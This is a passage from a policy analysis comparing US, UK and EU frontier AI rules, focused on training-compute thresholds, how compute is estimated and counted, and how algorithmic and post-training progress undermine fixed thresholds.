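# Aligning AI safety rules across the US, UK and EU: compute thresholds, voluntary commitments and international agreements

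## Frontier models, training compute and the three jurisdictions

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A handful of companies build these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. They generally sell the same model on both sides of the Atlantic, but governments there treat it differently. The European Union has a binding law for these models. In the United States, several states have passed laws, while the federal government relies mostly on voluntary arrangements and occasionally intervenes forcefully. In the United Kingdom, a government institute tests models, but no statute so far requires companies to allow the testing.

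Proposals to align these rules rely on existing compute thresholds and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a rule applies to a model or its developer. The commitments are a set of promises from the Seoul summit in May 2024. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that 20 leading AI companies have signed them. Each signatory promises to write a safety framework stating which severe risks the company tests for, what results trigger action and what safeguards follow.

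### How developers make a frontier model

A model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, that set how strongly each unit in a layered network passes its signal to the next. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, which is why many frontier rules include a duty to guard them.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, divides AI development into six stages. Most of the computation goes into pre-training. Developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly after each mistake. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a "base model" that has broad knowledge but is unrefined. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

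Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it further on a chosen set of examples, such as a large collection of radiological images. In reinforcement learning, they reward good outputs and penalise bad ones, based on human preferences or on answers that a computer can check, as in mathematics and code. This stage used to take little compute. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) reports that fine-tuning usually took around 1% of the compute used for pre-training, and that the largest share they knew of was 14%, apart from one small robotics model. Over 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report*, gains in capability came increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer while they answer.

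Before deployment, developers combine the model with other parts into a system. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, including GPT-5, with a chat window, filters and web access. The company may then sell access over the internet and keep the weights private, or it may publish the weights for anyone to download, after which it cannot recall them. It may also use the model only internally. Outsiders know least about internal use, and rules that apply only when a product goes on sale do not cover it.

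### Counting computation

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. Training compute is the total number of these steps that go into training a model. A chip's speed is a different quantity, which engineers measure in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). The two fit together simply:

training compute = number of chips × FLOP/s per chip × seconds of running × share of peak speed achieved

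Heim and Koessler give the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week at full speed. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the figure in President Biden's 2023 order on AI, would therefore take about 530,000 chip-weeks, or 53,000 chips for ten weeks. Real training runs fall well short of peak speed. At 40% of peak, the same run would take 1.3 million chip-weeks. Newer chips are faster, so they would need fewer chip-weeks.

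People who write about these rules often confuse the total number of operations used to train a model with the number that hardware can perform per second. CSIS's comparison, careful in most respects, spells out FLOPs as "floating-point operations per second". The mistake matters because a threshold for total operations identifies models, whereas one for operations per second identifies data centres. Biden's order used both, with a reporting duty for models above a training total and another for computing clusters above a certain capacity per second.

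No standard method exists for measuring a model's training compute. Heim and Koessler do not think the details are critical, because the compute used in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year when they wrote. At that rate, an error of 30% equals a little over two months of growth. An error of that size matters little for following the trend, but it matters more to a company whose training run is close to a legal threshold.

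Regulators like compute because it leaves traces outside the company. Tens of thousands of chips have to come from a manufacturer and be housed and powered, and many developers rent them from a cloud provider that keeps its own records. A model's weights, by contrast, can't simply be read to find out how dangerous it is. A company can estimate its total compute before training begins, and Heim and Koessler add that the provider can confirm the usage afterwards without learning the developer's trade secrets. Compute governance means using chips, data centres and training compute to decide whom to regulate, to monitor them or to enforce a rule. Verification means checking claims or compliance without a government having to take a company's or another state's word.

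Some AI training is becoming harder to detect. The *International AI Safety Report* describes methods for spreading a training run over several data centres, and "distillation", in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one at a fraction of the cost. Even with these methods, the leading developers still need enormous concentrations of chips to advance the frontier.

### Rules on models and rules on uses

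The subject here is model-level governance, meaning rules that apply to a model and its developer regardless of how the model is later used. If a bank builds a loan-scoring tool on a model it rents from OpenAI, a government can regulate the bank, because a bad score may unfairly deny someone credit. It can also regulate OpenAI, because the model might help somebody write malicious code, whatever the bank does with it. Only the regulation of OpenAI is model-level governance. Rules on particular uses, such as hiring or credit, are included only where they overlap with model-level rules.

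The EU's AI Act contains both kinds. Among the "high-risk" uses that the European Commission's *AI Act* page lists are software that sorts job applicants' CVs and credit scoring that can cost a citizen a loan. Separate provisions cover general-purpose models. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) quotes the Act's definition, which turns on whether a model "displays significant generality" and can competently do many distinct tasks, however the developer markets it. Within that class the Act picks out models "with systemic risk", meaning risk of large-scale harm, and puts its heaviest model-level duties on their developers. (The *International AI Safety Report* uses "systemic risk" for something else, the effects of widespread AI use on jobs and human autonomy, so the phrase needs care.)

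The EU has delayed the AI Act's rules for some high-risk systems, but not its rules for general-purpose models. The delay comes from the AI Omnibus, a 2026 amendment that the European Parliament backed by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for employment and credit, will now apply from 2 December 2027. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) dates the amendment to 27 July. On 2 August, the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, as it announced in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

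### Who holds the powers

In the EU, the key body is the AI Office, part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. It can demand information from model developers, run its own evaluations, require corrective action and impose sanctions. The European Commission's *European AI Office* page lists more than 125 staff in six units, one of which deals with AI safety. That may be too few. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports an estimate from the think tank Pour Demain that supervising general-purpose models alone will need at least 160 people by 2030. The Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

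Authority is more scattered in the US. The White House directs federal agencies through executive orders, which the next president can revoke. Congress could pass a national law that overrides state laws, but it has not done so for frontier models. In 2025 it considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws and dropped it. Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections, partly because voters were worried about AI and data centres, according to Financial Times reporting summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). California, New York and Illinois have enacted their own frontier AI laws.

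The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department, handles federal testing. It evaluates models before release under agreements with the companies. In May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to its partners, OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often provide versions with safeguards weakened or removed so that testers can see what the model itself can do.

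Britain's counterpart is the AI Security Institute. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister Kanishka Narayan (2026) said it works with the national security community and companies to deepen the government's understanding of frontier risks. Its legal powers are weak. In November 2026, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) put three missing measures near the top of its list of gaps in British safeguards: statutory powers for model access, mandatory incident reporting and a power to stop a dangerous model.

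The British government has wavered on whether to fill those gaps. In July 2024 the new Labour government said it would seek legislation on "the most powerful artificial intelligence models", but named no bill, Coulter reported for Reuters. Its programme in May 2026 still included no AI bill, as Jones (2026) noted in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill*. That October, ministers proposed an addition to a cybersecurity bill that would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms, according to Smith (2026) in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. The same month, Breese (2026) wrote in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was still struggling to agree how far the rules should go and which risks they should address.

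### How the governments came to differ

In late 2023 the US, UK and EU were moving in roughly the same direction. In October, Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers of the largest models to report to the government. In November Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, hosted governments and company executives at Bletchley Park for the first AI Safety Summit and launched the first AI Safety Institute. The EU hurriedly added rules for general-purpose models to its draft AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. The US changed course in January 2025, when President Trump revoked Biden's order on returning to office. That December he signed an order creating a task force to challenge state AI laws. The British institute also replaced "safety" with "security" in its name, its American counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and the summit series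 dropped "safety" from its title.

Concern about safety returned in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities across major operating systems on its own. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said the White House was studying an order under which such models would reach the public only after they had been "proven safe". The June order only set up a voluntary scheme for early government access. But according to CSIS, the government also used export controls on 12 June to cut off non-US citizens from Mythos and a second Anthropic model, Fable. Two weeks later it allowed Anthropic to supply some "trusted" American firms, according to the South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). An administration committed to deregulation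 had therefore blocked a frontier model and then chosen who could use it, and no frontier AI statute set out when it would do so again.

### Three ways to join up different rules

Diplomats and trade lawyers distinguish several ways of making one country's rules work with another's. One is harmonisation, which means giving the rules the same content. In aircraft certification, for example, American and European airworthiness codes both require that everyone aboard a large airliner can get out within 90 seconds with half the exits blocked. The AI Act also calls its rules "harmonised", but there the word refers only to the EU's 27 member states, which now share one text, and not to the US or UK.

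Under mutual recognition, each regulator accepts the other's tests or certificates but keeps its own law. For example, a European manufacturer doesn't have to repeat every test for American inspectors before selling a plane in the US. Under equivalence, one side decides that meeting the other's rule satisfies its own. This can be one-way, and the government that grants it can usually withdraw it.

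The comparison with aviation makes AI testing look slightly better than it is. Aviation authorities trust each other's certificates because they agree on what the tests measure, such as whether a cabin can be evacuated in 90 seconds. For frontier models, the *International AI Safety Report* warns that tests before release do not reliably predict how a model will behave after release. Two regulators could therefore accept each other's paperwork in full and still not know whether the model is safe.

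## How a compute threshold selects which models are regulated

Two regulators can accept each other's paperwork on a model only if both have decided that the model requires it. In the EU and in the American states with frontier AI laws, that decision starts with an estimate of the compute used to train the model. A developer can calculate this estimate from the model's design or from the training hardware.

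### Estimating training compute

The design route uses a short formula:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of active parameters (the weights used to process each piece of text), and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Running a token forward through the network takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working backwards to find how each parameter should change takes about four more.

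A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens therefore needs

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

which is above the EU's line of 10²⁵ for systemic-risk models and well below California's 10²⁶. With 1 trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, the sum is

6 × 10¹² × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP

and the model is above both.

A small model can take more compute to train than a larger one if its developer uses much more data. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how the Commission will apply the AI Act, include estimates of training compute for eight small models. One has 3.8 billion parameters and took 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. Another has only 600 million parameters but took 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens, about eleven times as many as the first.

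The word "active" matters for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only part of the network. The Commission gives its formula, which uses the total number of parameters, for "dense" models, in which every parameter is used for every token. If the trillion-parameter model above were a mixture of experts that used 50 billion parameters per token, its training compute would be 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below both thresholds, but the formula with total parameters would still give 1.2 × 10²⁶. The guidelines also offer a more general calculation that avoids this overestimate by multiplying the number of passes through the network by the operations in each pass.

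The hardware route uses the chip calculation described earlier. In one of the European Commission's examples, an image model took 200,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's A100. At 300 trillion operations a second and 50% utilisation, that comes to about 10²³ FLOP. On Nvidia's newer H100, which has a peak of 989 trillion operations a second, the 1.2 × 10²⁶ model would need about 31,000 chips for 90 days at the same utilisation, and the 1.2 × 10²⁵ model about 3,100. A cloud provider making this calculation needs to know the numerical precision used, because chips run faster on less precise numbers and the Commission counts every operation equally.

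Developers may use any method they judge accurate to within 30%. For the smaller of the two invented models, the true total could be anywhere from 8.4 × 10²⁴ to 1.56 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A company could therefore follow the guidance in good faith and still be wrong about whether its model is above the threshold.

### The case for compute as an initial filter

Regulators want to identify models that could cause large-scale harm, but nobody can measure that potential directly before a model exists. Heim and Koessler argue that compute is the best available substitute because three correlations link it to harm. More compute lowers a model's "loss", the error in its predictions, following regular patterns that researchers call scaling laws. Lower loss tends to bring greater capabilities. Greater capabilities mean more damage if someone misuses the model, and more people relying on it if it fails.

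None of these links is perfect, and Heim and Koessler call compute "a very crude proxy for risk". For instance, capabilities can improve abruptly as loss falls. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, gives the example of GPT-3, whose early versions scored close to zero on an arithmetic test. Performance then rose sharply at about 2 × 10²² FLOP.

Compute is an imprecise measure, but its convenience partly makes up for that. Companies can estimate it in advance and cloud providers can check it, so a rule can require a developer to protect the model's weights during the training run. Compute is also harder to game than a test score. A developer could lower a model's score on a particular benchmark without making the model much weaker, but using less compute with the same methods generally does weaken it.

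Training with more compute also costs more, so a compute threshold spares small developers. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the compute for a final training run costs about $7 million at 10²⁵ FLOP and $70 million at 10²⁶, excluding staff and earlier experiments. Few universities or start-ups spend that much on one model. A fixed threshold protects them less over time, because the amount of computation a dollar buys on AI chips has historically doubled about every two years.

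They conclude that a threshold should work only as an initial filter. Crossing it should trigger duties that place relatively little burden on a developer whose model was selected by mistake, such as notifying the government, testing the model and assessing its risks. The test results should then determine which safeguards the developer needs, and regulators should be willing to lift any precaution that turns out to be unnecessary. The EU already regulates large online platforms this way. A platform with 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess its systemic risks, even though reaching that number doesn't itself make it dangerous.

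Heim and Koessler would not tie most AI rules to a compute threshold. Bias in a hiring tool depends on how an employer uses it, and a model of any size can infringe copyright.

### The lines governments have drawn

The EU uses two compute thresholds. Article 51 of the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities" and belongs in the systemic-risk class. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines set a lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP, above which a model normally counts as general-purpose if it can also generate language, or turn text into images or video. The Commission allows exceptions. A model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose even at 10²⁴ FLOP, and an unusually versatile model can qualify below 10²³ FLOP.

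The American figure comes from Biden's 2023 order, which set a threshold of 10²⁶ for general models and 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Trump revoked the order, but California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10²⁶ and pair it with annual revenue of $500 million. Under California's law, a developer that trains a model above 10²⁶ has some duties regardless of its revenue, and fuller ones if it took in more than $500 million the year before. CSIS instead treats the revenue figure as a condition of being covered at all.

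Some state bills have set thresholds based on spending, either alongside FLOP or instead of it. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have covered models above 10²⁶ FLOP only if the compute cost at least $100 million. A pending Michigan bill would cover a model that cost over $5 million in compute if its developer spent over $100 million on compute for models in the previous 12 months. CSIS thinks the $5 million figure is aimed at cheap but capable models like China's DeepSeek-R1, which reportedly cost $6 million.

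The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026) lists other rules and drafts with figures near 10²⁶: South Korea's AI Framework Act, a framework from the Chinese standards committee TC260, and the draft Great American AI Act, a federal bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026. However, the paper compares them only loosely, describing the Korean figure as a "reference point", the Chinese tier as "near the same marker" and the American one as "comparable".

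| Rule | Compute line (FLOP) | Other test | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Commission guidelines | 10²³ | Generates language, or images or video from text | Non-binding guidance |
| EU, AI Act, Article 51 | 10²⁵ | None, but the Commission can add models below the line | In force |
| US, Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ | Lower line of 10²³ for biological sequence models | Revoked in 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Revenue over $500 million for the fuller duties | Enacted |
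| New York, RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Revenue of $500 million, as in California | Enacted |
| South Korea, AI Framework Act | About 10²⁶ | Capability and impact on society | Enacted |
| China, TC260 framework | Near 10²⁶ | Separate tier for advanced systems | Standards framework |
| US, Great American AI Act | Comparable to 10²⁶ | Not settled | Discussion draft |
| UK | None | None | No frontier AI statute |

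### What goes into the total

Two laws with the same compute threshold can cover different models if they count compute differently. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* points out that published estimates of training compute usually cover only the final pre-training run. The EU, by contrast, requires developers to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including fine-tuning and the compute used to produce any existing weights that they merge into the model. California's law also counts the compute a developer uses for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes.

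Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training compute. They argue that scaling laws describe pre-training, that fine-tuning adds little to the total, and that developers would otherwise have to measure compute again for every new version. The growth of post-training since 2024 has weakened the argument that fine-tuning adds little. Heim and Koessler also cite estimates that enhancements after pre-training can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would.

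Synthetic data, which is training material generated by another model, can add a great deal to a model's compute total. If the data are not public, the European Commission counts all the computation used to generate them, so a company that generates 100 answers and trains on the best 10 has to count all 100. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so a trillion-parameter model that generates 5 trillion tokens of training data uses about 10²⁵ FLOP, which is the EU threshold, even before the new model's own training is counted.

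The Commission does not count compute used for safety tests, failed experiments or generating synthetic data that anyone can download. It also does not count the compute that trained the large "parent" model in distillation. A small model could therefore stay below the 10²⁵ threshold even if it got much of its ability from a parent far above it, although the compute used to generate any private training data would still count.

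Under the EU's one-third rule, a company that modifies another company's model becomes responsible for the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. That limit is 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the model trained with 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. For the one trained with 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, it is 4 × 10²⁵, four times the EU's systemic-risk threshold. If the original is a systemic-risk model and the modifier can neither learn nor estimate its training compute, the limit is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. For the larger model, this is about one-twelfth of the limit that would apply if its developer had published the figure.

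The European Commission admits that few modifications currently reach these levels. When one does, the Commission's *General FAQ* says the modifier need only document its own changes and new training data, but a company that modifies a systemic-risk model this much also takes on the systemic-risk duties. California's SB 1047 would instead have used a fixed figure, treating a covered model as new once someone had fine-tuned it with more than 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

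### Getting out of the EU class, or into it

A model that crosses 10²⁵ is presumed to belong to the regulated class, but its developer can contest this. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that the model will meet it, which often means before training begins. With the notice, it can use actual or forecast benchmark results to argue that the model does not match the most advanced ones. The burden of proof is on the developer, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. According to the Commission, even good safeguards do not justify removing a model from the class, because the model still poses the risks they address.

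The comparison with "the most advanced models" changes as those models improve. A model trained with 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have had little chance of an exemption in 2023, when the leading model, GPT-4, was at about 2 × 10²⁵. The same model should have a much better chance now. The Commission says it will consider how far a model exceeds the threshold, along with any other evidence of its capabilities.

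The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reproduces the criteria, which include the number of parameters, the size or quality of the data and the training compute. For models that run AI agents, the Commission says autonomy or the use of tools can be decisive. A developer can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

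Article 51 requires the European Commission to change the threshold when necessary for it to "reflect the state of the art". The Commission does this by delegated act, which lets it amend details of an EU law without passing a new one. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). In February 2026, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that by April the Commission had still not committed to a change, although tens of models were about to cross the threshold.

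### How many models are above each line

Nobody outside the companies knows exactly how many models exceed each threshold. Using data from the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted three models above 10²⁶ FLOP in May 2026 (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and around fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. An older Epoch AI list, which runs only to mid-2025, has 33 models at or above 10²⁵ and another 22 that might be. It is probably longer because it includes models on weaker evidence. At least 324 models were probably above the EU's lower threshold of 10²³ by May 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025).

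The main difficulty is that developers rarely publish how much compute they used to train a model. Epoch AI marks only one of the 33 models on the list, Inflection-2, as having a total directly from its developer. Epoch AI could not give a total for eight others, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of 70 notable base models released in 2023, 26 had no known training compute.

When developers don't disclose how much compute they used to train a model, Epoch AI often estimates it from test scores. On models whose compute it already knew, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It estimated 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Qwen-2.5 72B, a Chinese model trained with 7.9 × 10²⁴, which wrongly put the model above the EU threshold. The same uncertainty affects the US threshold of 10²⁶. CSIS places GPT-4.5 above it, but Epoch AI lists the model at 6.4 × 10²⁵, and if that figure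 is too low by a factor of 2.2, GPT-4.5 is above the threshold.

CSIS concludes that the California and New York laws would in practice cover only xAI and OpenAI. That looks too narrow, because Epoch AI lists a speculative estimate of 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and the three models CSIS counts do not include Mythos, which the US government considered dangerous enough to restrict. A model's absence from the count is weak evidence about its size, and the legal duty depends on the developer's own records, which outsiders have not seen.

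Forecasts are no more reliable. In May 2025 Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, with scenarios ranging from 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. Epoch counts each large training run once, so a reasoning model built on an existing base model does not add to the total. The three models that CSIS found are far fewer than this projection implies. Missing compute figures explain part of the gap, but developers also changed their approach. GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP for pre-training if it had followed the trend of earlier GPT models, but Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that it did not.

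### Whom a common line would add or drop

If the American states lowered their thresholds to the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP, many more developers would come under American law, and nothing would change in the EU. By Epoch AI's estimates, these developers would include Meta (Llama 3.1-405B, 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP), Nvidia (Nemotron-4 340B, 1.8 × 10²⁵) and the French company Mistral (Mistral Large 2, 2.1 × 10²⁵). Saudi Aramco and several Chinese developers also have models in this range. If the states kept their revenue test, the smaller companies would still avoid the fuller duties.

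Raising the EU threshold to 10²⁶ would remove the presumption of systemic risk from 23 of the 25 listed models that have a numerical estimate, leaving only Grok-3 and, speculatively, Claude Opus 4. By CSIS's later count, about 15 of 18 models would lose it. The 23 include both of Mistral's listed models, which helps explain French interest in a higher threshold. Many of the others, such as the original GPT-4, are so far behind today's leading models that they hardly fit the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities. Models like o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are harder cases because they were among the most capable of their time and have no public compute figure. The Commission could still designate any of these models individually.

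A third proposal, from a 2026 report by the think tank Strategic Foresight Group, is a global compact on extreme AI risks. As GCSP describes it, the compact would cover systems at or above roughly 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP that also show capabilities "well beyond the prior state of the art". Governments would review the band as algorithms improve and use it only for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation and loss of control.

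The capability condition makes this narrower than California's rule even at the bottom of the band. GPT-4.5, which Transformer says was widely seen as disappointing, would probably not meet the condition, whatever its compute. At the top of the band, the rule would exclude every model with a numerical estimate on Epoch AI's list, since the largest, Grok-3, is estimated at 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A law would also need a single number instead of a band, because a company planning a run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP could not otherwise tell whether the rule applied to it.

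## Where compute thresholds fail and what can supplement them

If the US, UK and EU agreed on a single compute threshold, such as 10²⁵ FLOP, it would stay fixed while developers changed how they build models. Developers learn to get more from each operation, add capability after pre-training, and train small models on the outputs of large ones. They also rarely publish how much compute they use, so outsiders may never learn which models exceeded the threshold.

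### More capability from the same compute

Better data, network designs and training procedures let developers reach a given capability with less compute. If the compute needed falls by a factor r each year, a tenfold fall takes

years = ln 10 / ln r

If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of r = 3 each year, it falls tenfold in ln 10 / ln 3 = 2.303 / 1.099, or 2.1 years. A capability that first appears at 10²⁶ FLOP would then be available at 10²⁵ FLOP about two years later, and a law with a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would miss every model that reached it with the smaller amount.

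*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of r. Epoch AI found that the training compute needed for a set level of performance halves about every eight months, which makes r about 2.8. In 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed about 4. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimated about 3 in *The Price of Progress*. They worked from the falling price of running open models, after allowing for cheaper hardware, rather than from training compute, so the three estimates agree less than they seem to.

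Patel and Han (2026) found a lower rate in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They combined the public training recipes and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on the combinations and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data accounted for a 12-fold gain in efficiency and better models for a 3.7-fold gain, which together make about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9 times a year. But their largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, a millionth of the EU threshold, and some methods help more as models grow. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which a mixture of experts saves only about 10% of compute at 10²⁰ FLOP but is equivalent to four times as much compute at 10²⁵. The rate for frontier developers is therefore probably above 1.9 times a year.

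| Estimate | r (per year) | Years for a tenfold fall | Compute that matches today's 10²⁵ FLOP after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, small models | 1.9 | 3.6 | 4 × 10²³ |
| Epoch AI, training compute | 2.8 | 2.2 | 6 × 10²² |
| Gundlach and colleagues, from prices | 3 | 2.1 | 4 × 10²² |
| Amodei's guess | 4 | 1.7 | 10²² |

The newest measurement is harder to use. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis of these figures for the evaluation group METR, found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast. This does not mean that r is seven times larger, because loss falls both when a developer improves its methods and when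 it uses more compute, which a threshold already counts.

The pseudonymous forum commenter gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that public information explains most of the jump. In gw's account, OpenAI failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, with more compute than it could use before. If so, part of the acceleration will not repeat. The loss figures alone can't show whether this account is right, because they don't show how much compute went into each model.

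Even without acceleration, the progress shown in the table would weaken a fixed treaty threshold. If governments wrote 10²⁵ FLOP into a treaty and took five years to amend it, even the slowest estimate implies that a developer could by then match today's 10²⁵ model with a twenty-fourth of the compute. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight treaty proposals, four of which would prohibit training above specific thresholds, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. Two of these four ban runs above 10²⁷ and require licensing or monitoring from 10²⁵. At r = 3, a capability that takes a banned run today would need too little compute to be monitored in a little over four years. According to METR's analysis, a trend can hold for more than three years and then break within months, so a treaty should not rely on a formula that lowers the threshold at a constant rate either.

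A regulator could lower the threshold as methods improve, but that would bring in more developers, many of them small. Even if the threshold stays where it is, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 165 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 will exceed 10²⁶. Heim and Koessler describe a dilemma in which efficiency gains are a reason both to lower the threshold, to keep catching a given capability, and to raise it, to spare small developers. They treat r as the fastest rate at which the threshold might have to fall. If society learns to defend itself against a capability, for example by patching the software flaws that models find, the threshold can fall more slowly or even rise.

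A fixed compute threshold is also easier to defend than its critics usually allow, because new capabilities tend to appear first in the largest training runs. A threshold that catches those runs lets regulators see a capability roughly two years before it can be reached with a tenth of the compute, though this helps only if they use that time.

### Capability added by reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing the base model's pretraining loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, a reasoning model, had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning.

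The pattern holds over a longer period. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads OpenAI's figures as showing little difference in pre-training between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Nearly all of the company's progress in that time came from post-training and the move to reasoning models. Across the industry, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models on three of four measures. Those three measures emphasise programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so progress in other abilities may not have sped up as much.

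Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much of the progress in open-weight models comes from something other than better base models. Ivanov fitted the scores of 19 open-weight reasoning models on Epoch AI's capability index to their release dates and their base models' loss (perplexity is another way of expressing loss). The models were released between January 2025 and July 2026. With loss held constant, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models as a group, so about half of the progress did not depend on a better base model. The 95% confidence interval for that share runs from 35% to 75%, and Ivanov is unsure whether the result carries over to the leading closed models.

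In 2024, Heim and Koessler expected post-training to bring steady gains, but not to let a model skip several generations of growth in pre-training compute. Judging by OpenAI's record, it did something close to that. Their advice to measure only pre-training compute has also turned out to be poor. The EU and California chose better by counting reinforcement learning too.

Counting the compute used for reinforcement learning solves only part of the problem, because an operation spent on it may add more capability than one spent on pre-training. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* says DeepSeek-R1 matched OpenAI's o1, one of the best models of its day, at what was presumably a fraction of the development cost. At the prices Heim and Koessler used, R1's reported $6 million would buy a little under 10²⁵ FLOP, so R1 was probably below the EU's threshold and far below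 California's. Heim and Koessler suggest a safety margin. A regulator worried about models at 10²⁶ FLOP could set the threshold at 10²⁵ to allow for later improvements, though this would probably still have missed R1.

### Computation when the model runs

A trained model can also do better if it works longer on each question, or tries many times and keeps the best answer. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that every existing compute threshold is based on training alone and leaves out this later computation, called inference. It suggests that a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10²⁴ in one that makes repeated attempts.

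Adding inference to the total would not work well, because the amounts that matter are so small. Take a model with 100 billion parameters that makes 10,000 attempts at a problem, each 1,000 tokens long. At two operations per parameter per token, the whole effort comes to

2 × 10¹¹ × 10³ × 10⁴ = 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

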